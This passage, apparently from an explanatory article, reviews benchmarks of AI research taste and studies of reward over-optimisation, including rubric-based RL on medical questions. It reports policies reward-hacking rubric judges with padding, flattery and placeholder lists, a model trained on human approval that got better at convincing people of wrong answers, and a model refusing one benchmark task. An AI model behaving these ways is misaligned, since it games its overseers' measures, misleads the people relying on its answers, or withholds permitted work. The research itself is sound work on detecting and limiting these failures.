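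Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, as the reward for an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up studies. The judge compares every idea in the group with every other, and the reward for idea i is

r_i = (number of ideas that i beats) / (G − 1),

where G is the size of the group. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five others earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

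Three LLMs voted on whether the trained generator's idea or the original model's idea had more potential. The 30-billion-parameter generator won for 81.5% of 200 test papers. When Tong and colleagues instead trained it against a judge that had not been trained on citations, it won for 73.0%, so most of the improvement over an even split did not require citation data. The gap was larger on seed papers published after the training period, where the generator won for 83.0% with the citation-trained judge and 70.5% with the other.

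The judge learned from citations, but nobody carried out any of these ideas, so the final test of the generator measured only LLMs' opinions. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that those opinions may not reflect the ideas' real impact.

### Fashion and fame

Papers also collect citations because their topics are fashionable or their authors are famous, so Tong and colleagues ran two further tests. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same narrow field and the same quarter of the year. The second used 245 pairs that a program had matched by topic. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. They conclude that author, institution and broad topic don't fully explain the judge's success, though they accept that these tests can't remove every bias.

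This addresses the worry about fame better than the worry about fashion. A famous author's name helps both of her papers, and the judge doesn't see names. But one of her papers may use a technique that is popular that year while the other doesn't. In one correct prediction, the judge chose a paper about a training algorithm over one about generating training data, partly because algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it would have applied equally to a mediocre algorithm. The judge's success at predicting online attention also suggests that it learned something about popularity.

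Citations also accumulate slowly. Tong and colleagues point out that some papers attract little notice at first and become influential much later. The papers from 2025 had had little time to be cited at all. And each citation is a choice by another researcher, so a citation count is closer to a large poll taken after the work is finished than to the result of an experiment.

### Taste as computing time saved

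*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores work by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, each with a score that a program can calculate. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret but published one they had decided not to use. The goal in that task is to select the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

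The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment and continues until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Because every researcher has the same coding agent, differences in programming skill should matter little.

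Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. A model's score is its *compute multiplier*,

multiplier = (hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score) / (hours the model needs to reach it).

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after using all 40 hours of computing time, while the model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes with 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, because the model matched the expert in half the time. Its further progress to 1.5 doesn't count. If the model had instead used all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25.

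The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its average is almost the same, 2.25, when everyone is compared on the other seven. Each task had about three experts, so a different group might have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

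The multiplier measures speed more than quality. Since December 2025 the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main caveat is that they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, so a researcher who starts with a poor idea soon finds out. These conditions are close to ideal for learning but rare in research. The tasks also leave out the choice of which problem to work on.

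To see how much the clear score helped, they withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could also see the score while they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest ones first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A language model with access to the literature classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that introduced a truly new component. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so these tasks may not require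 invention.

### Running the experiments that came last

Researchers seldom learn what their rejected experiments would have shown. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Separate coding agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

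The study judges forecasts by results, since each experiment either passes its threshold or doesn't. For rankings, it relies on the informed opinion of three language models, which audit the finished experiments and rate how valuable they were. The auditors and other model judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

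Kanke measured the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well when it saw only the paper and the five descriptions, so the model's search through the code and literature had not measurably improved its forecasts.

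The rankings were less impressive. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model wrote down first was the most valued almost as often, with a difference of 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). The models wrote obvious experiments first and then ranked them largely in the order they had written them. No people did the task, so it is unknown whether researchers would rank their own ideas better.

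One set of experiments also shows how much a result can depend on the definition of success. Four proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Model reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea. Three proposals passed because they had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because it had required 8 points.

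### What researchers went on to publish

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a research community's later choices as their standard. They gave six language models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers published in those fields in 2026.

One measure compares the earlier papers that each document cites, and the other compares the documents' ideas. To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a second model identifies which of these five parts match. Rarer matches count for more, because each matching part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. The weight is 2 when p = 1/4 and 4 when p = 1/16.

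Even human papers seldom share ideas with each other, scoring between 10.5% and 13.9%. The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Their proposals were much more likely to share a human paper's problem than its approach. For example, a 2026 paper reduced the overhead of loading parts of a large model by retraining the component that chooses which parts to use. One AI proposal addressed the same overhead by predicting which parts would be needed and fetching them early, without changing the large model.

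A good proposal may still fail to match any of the 2026 papers. The researchers behind those papers could respond to events in 2026, which the literature given to the models didn't cover, and a proposal that nobody else thought of could be the best one. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was wider for expected success, at 50 against 71, and wider still for proposals and papers with no counterpart in the other group, at 47 against 72. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

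The evidence for this has two weaknesses. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may have marked some down for seeming AI-written. The papers were also a selected group, since researchers usually abandon ideas that don't work rather than publish them. A fairer comparison would include people's untested proposals.

Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models in the study, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from the reviewers. A developer who used the matching score as a reward could therefore favour the model whose proposals experts rated lowest.

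### Ahead on one measure, behind on another

Claude Opus 5 roughly equalled the best human attempts on four TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, but its predictions of researchers' preferences in TASTE were close to chance. The two tests require different skills. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score after each experiment, so the model can recover from bad ideas. In TASTE, the model must choose between whole projects without feedback.

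They also differ in what a model can achieve. On TasteVal a model can beat the experts, because the score doesn't depend on them. When experts' preferences are the answer key, a model with better judgement than theirs may look worse. Suppose one project in each pair really is better, a researcher picks it 60% of the time and a model picks it 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is

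0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

of the time. A second researcher who is right only 60% of the time, but shares most of the first one's habits, would agree with her far more often and get a higher score than the model. This could explain some of the low scores on TASTE. But a model that can't tell good projects from bad would also score near 50%, and nobody has run the projects to find out which explanation is right.

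### Late results and early opinions

Results can show that an expert is wrong, but they arrive late unless a program can check the task, and they exist only for work that somebody chose to do. Experts can judge any piece of work on the day it is finished, but they may be wrong in ways that more opinions won't reveal.

One way to use both experts' opinions and results is to learn from old cases whose outcomes are known, as Fan and colleagues did when they showed a model what had happened after each research proposal. The lawyer's firm could take contracts from ten years ago and ask lawyers who don't know how the deals turned out which clauses belong in a one-page summary. It could then look up which clauses the parties later argued about. If one lawyer's summaries included those clauses more often than her colleagues' summaries of the same length, the metric should probably follow her on what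 to include.

The firm can't learn much from her record on old disputes about whether her summaries are clear. It could test clarity separately by asking clients questions about what they had read. For tone, the only evidence may be which version people prefer, in which case the metric would still have to follow somebody's opinion.

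## What goes wrong when a model is trained against the metric?

Whether a firm builds its metric on lawyers' opinions or on later disputes, it can test the metric only on existing work, and training then produces work of a different kind. Suppose the lawyer judged 500 summaries of 150 to 400 words and usually preferred the longer of two because it left out less. A reward model trained on her verdicts may add a little to the score for every extra sentence. Its scores will match her preferences on held-back summaries, since those fall in the same range of lengths. But a policy can raise its reward by writing 2,000 words, which no client would read. She never judged a summary that long, so her verdicts contain no evidence against it.

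Random errors do less harm. Suppose a score equals true quality plus unrelated noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has half the variance of the quality. Outputs chosen for high scores are then partly lucky, and each extra point of score brings, on average, 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, of a point of quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it doesn't fall. It can fall only if the errors are of another kind, such as a preference for length that was harmless among the summaries the specialist judged.

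### The over-optimisation curve

The standard measurement of this effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while checking the gold score.

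They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original. For each output the trained policy writes, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, so it is about 2.3 if outputs are typically ten times likelier than before. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

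R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the early gain, and the second grows until it outweighs the first. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. True quality therefore peaks at

d = e^(α/β − 1).

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

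| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

By the last row, the gold score has lost everything it gained from training, though the proxy's score would still be rising. For any α and β, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Small improvements in the reward model have a large effect. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 41, and the best gold score rises from 1.79 to 2.24.

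Picking the best of n outputs, without any training, gave a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 2 for n = 20 and 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses a much larger KL divergence for a similar gain in score, so a given KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

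Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, although these were GPT-3 models and newer ones start with more knowledge. A larger policy did not over-optimise noticeably sooner. The gold score, used as the measure of "true quality", was itself a model's score, so the experiment doesn't show where a real expert's opinion would peak.

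### More data moves the peak slowly

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that this also leads to over-optimisation. When quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts, the same curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

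Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. Log M grows very slowly. A firm that goes from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles it, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

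Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, though log M itself did about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted outputs that an untrained policy had already written, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning and with human judges. If the rule holds, finding out what the metric misses is more useful than buying more comparisons.

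### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in medical rubrics. The researchers took answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions of each answer with the rubrics of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.

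On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The researchers summarised the results with a paired AUROC, which scores each pair 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the damaged version scores higher. HealthBench had the highest value, 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the damaged version. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, the value for guessing. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench questions tested, so its rubrics cover fewer of the facts that an error might change.

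The rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. They often covered bad treatments and advice to wait when a patient needed care. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they caught least, although the clinicians largely agreed that these could change treatment. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no difference to the score. A physician who writes a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" can't list every wrong number that might follow it.

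This weakness causes a benchmark to overrate some models, but in a reward it affects what the policy learns. If two answers differ only in the dose and get the same score, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so training never pushes the policy away from the wrong dose. If adding a dose earns points whether or not it is right, training pushes the policy to state a dose even when it can't reliably produce the right one.

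### What policies do with a rubric reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways that training against a rubric can go wrong. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave something out even though the judge applies it correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the results.

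To measure the first problem, they calculated what share of the criteria the judge had just started crediting were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed much lower, between 15% and 28%.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. If a criterion reads "states who can terminate and with how much notice", the judge might accept a summary that names the party but not the notice period. It might also infer a notice period that the summary never states, or accept any passage about termination. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was almost the same.

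The second problem remained even with the better judge. When the panel of three models judged medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows how their ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
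| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Answers became much longer during training and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria.

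Physicians' rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of HealthBench's weight on things an answer should contain. The policy trained with the better judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, while judges without a rubric rated its answers as worse than before. A developer who trained on rubrics and tested on HealthBench would have seen only the improvement. This casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported for rubric training.

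However, no physician compared the answers, so this gap is between models judging with a rubric and models judging without one. LLM judges have biases, but they usually favour long answers, so their dislike of these long answers is more convincing than a preference for them would have been.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with the newer Qwen3-8B. They scored its answers every 20 steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the hard part of HealthBench, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and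 every late science answer hit the length limit.

Other policies have learned to flatter the user or praise their own answers, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper introduces a testbed in which researchers give a judge a known bias and check whether the policy learns to exploit it. Knowing the bias makes it easier to test methods for detecting reward hacking.

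### Penalties and plain rewriting

TIGER, the system that trains a reward model on one researcher's taste in research ideas, has two defences against polished but empty proposals. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty. A separate quality judge scores the original from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. For each criterion, the idea loses (4 − s)/4 points, where s is its score. Ideas also lose up to 2 points for length, starting at 2,000 characters, and 2 points for a wrong format.

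Suppose the reward model gives a polished idea a taste score of 4.6. The idea has quality scores of 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4 and is 3,000 characters long, so it loses 1 point for quality and 1 for length, which leaves 2.6. A plainer idea with a taste score of 4.0, full marks for quality and a length of 1,900 characters loses no points, so it scores higher.

Gu and colleagues removed one part at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra compare each result with the full version on 76 requests. This was the same model whose preferences the policy had learned.

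| Part removed | Full version preferred |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Taste reward model | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

The policy trained on the learned taste with limits on format and length, but without the quality judge, ended up further from what Terra liked than the policy trained without any taste reward, and lost more often. The evidence for rewriting is weaker, since the full version would win at least 45 times in about 7% of trials if each comparison were decided by a coin toss.

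The quality judge's success may not carry over to people. Terra had rated ideas for novelty, significance and feasibility, so the penalties partly measured the same things as its taste. The two PhD researchers didn't compare the reduced versions. Gu and colleagues also say that someone still needs to check whether rewriting preserves an idea's content.

### Vetoes and ensembles

Merits elsewhere can outweigh a penalty but not a veto. Suppose a summary that gives a right to the wrong party would otherwise score 0.9, a sound one scores 0.7, and a veto sets the reward to zero whenever the judge spots the mistake. The faulty summary then earns less on average than the sound one if the judge catches more than 22% of such mistakes. Even a fairly poor judge could therefore discourage a fault that it sometimes recognises. But a veto does almost nothing about faults the judge almost never recognises,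 such as the wrong doses in Farrow and colleagues' test.

False alarms are also harmful under a veto. Farrow and colleagues added criteria for known types of error, and the judge caught 91% of invented evidence. But it also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. A policy trained with a veto on that criterion would learn not to cite recent research. The team also checked each claim against search results, using pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals. Still, a veto on every flagged claim would give more than half of the original answers no reward and bring back the stalled groups that a pass-or-fail reward produces. A small penalty for each flagged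 claim would be safer.

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score. If one model gives a padded summary 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, the policy receives only 0.4. This works when the models make different mistakes. If both learned from the same lawyer's preference for longer summaries, both may give the padded summary 0.9. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had the same limit. Its three strong models came from different companies, but all preferred the worse answers once they had to apply the same incomplete rubric.

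### Stopping in time

The simplest defence is to stop training near the point where true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the true quality it reached at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

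A developer can't tell when quality has peaked from the training reward, because the reward keeps rising afterwards. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, which is affordable every 20 steps but not for every output. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities closes as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In four runs, this measure followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. But the panel produced those scores by applying the rubric, so the measure can't be used to detect problems the rubric omits. Detecting those requires someone to compare outputs without using the rubric.

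### Changing the rubric during training

A policy can learn a trick, such as opening every answer with a list, because the same criterion rewards it at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They used the same selection for all answers to a prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for two 8-billion-parameter policies. One was trained on medical questions and tested on HealthBench-Hard, and the other was trained on science questions and tested on ResearchQA.

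| Criteria ignored at each step | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. Ignoring similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-copy of an ignored criterion would keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers did worse than leaving the rubric alone, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria. On ResearchQA, the ordinary policy at its peak was ten points better than the best of the others late in training, so a developer who could spot the peak would gain more by stopping there. Yang and colleagues trained each policy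 only once per setting, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

None of this adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. Other researchers revise the rubric during training, for instance by comparing pairs of outputs and writing new criteria from the differences. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work as a response to rubrics that miss behaviour that appears only during training. They list such revision among the natural next steps for research, along with reweighting the criteria and adding ones that penalise specific faults. This is similar to the lawyer revising her rubric after the thirtieth summary, but the new criteria will reflect her judgement only if she reads the new outputs.

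### New labels, and experts who are misled

Fresh expert judgements address the cause directly, because they cover outputs the expert had never seen. Once the policy starts writing 2,000-word summaries, the lawyer can rank a few against shorter ones, and the next reward model will learn that length stops helping. If she ranks five summaries every ten minutes, an hour a week would give 60 pairwise comparisons of the policy's latest work. She should see some of the highest-scoring outputs, where exploits are concentrated, and some chosen at random, so that the firm can still measure how often the metric agrees with her.

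Gu and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all trained without collecting new human labels, so their experiments don't show how much new labels would help. The benefit also depends on the expert seeing what is wrong. The lawyer will notice at once if a summary is 2,000 words long, but she may miss an incorrect notice period in a short, confidently worded one.

Suppose 80% of a policy's summaries are correct, and lawyers mistakenly approve one in ten of the incorrect ones. They approve 82% of the summaries overall (80% + 20% × 0.1). After more training, only 70% are correct, but the summaries read so well that lawyers approve six in ten of the incorrect ones. Overall approval rises to 88% (70% + 30% × 0.6). The policy would appear to have improved according to new labels, and a reward model that learned from them perfectly would push it further in the same direction.

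In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment on questions with known answers. Training on human approval made a model better at convincing people it was right without making it more accurate. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers on questions about long texts, and 18 points more likely on programming problems. They had only three to ten minutes for each answer, so a specialist with more time might have done better, though specialists are often short of time too. The researchers could detect the problem only because they knew the correct answers, and on a non-verifiable task the same result would have looked like an improvement.

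The lawyer's firm could check for this by planting errors, as Farrow and colleagues did. It could take 40 correct summaries from the latest policy, put a wrong notice period or a wrong party into half of them, and have lawyers review all 40 at their normal speed, then do the same with summaries from the original policy. If the lawyers catch 17 of 20 errors in the old summaries but only 9 of 20 in the new ones, their approval has become a worse guide to accuracy. The firm would then do better to have the lawyers check each right and notice period against the contract before they say which summary they prefer, because more labels of the same kind would not repair the metric.
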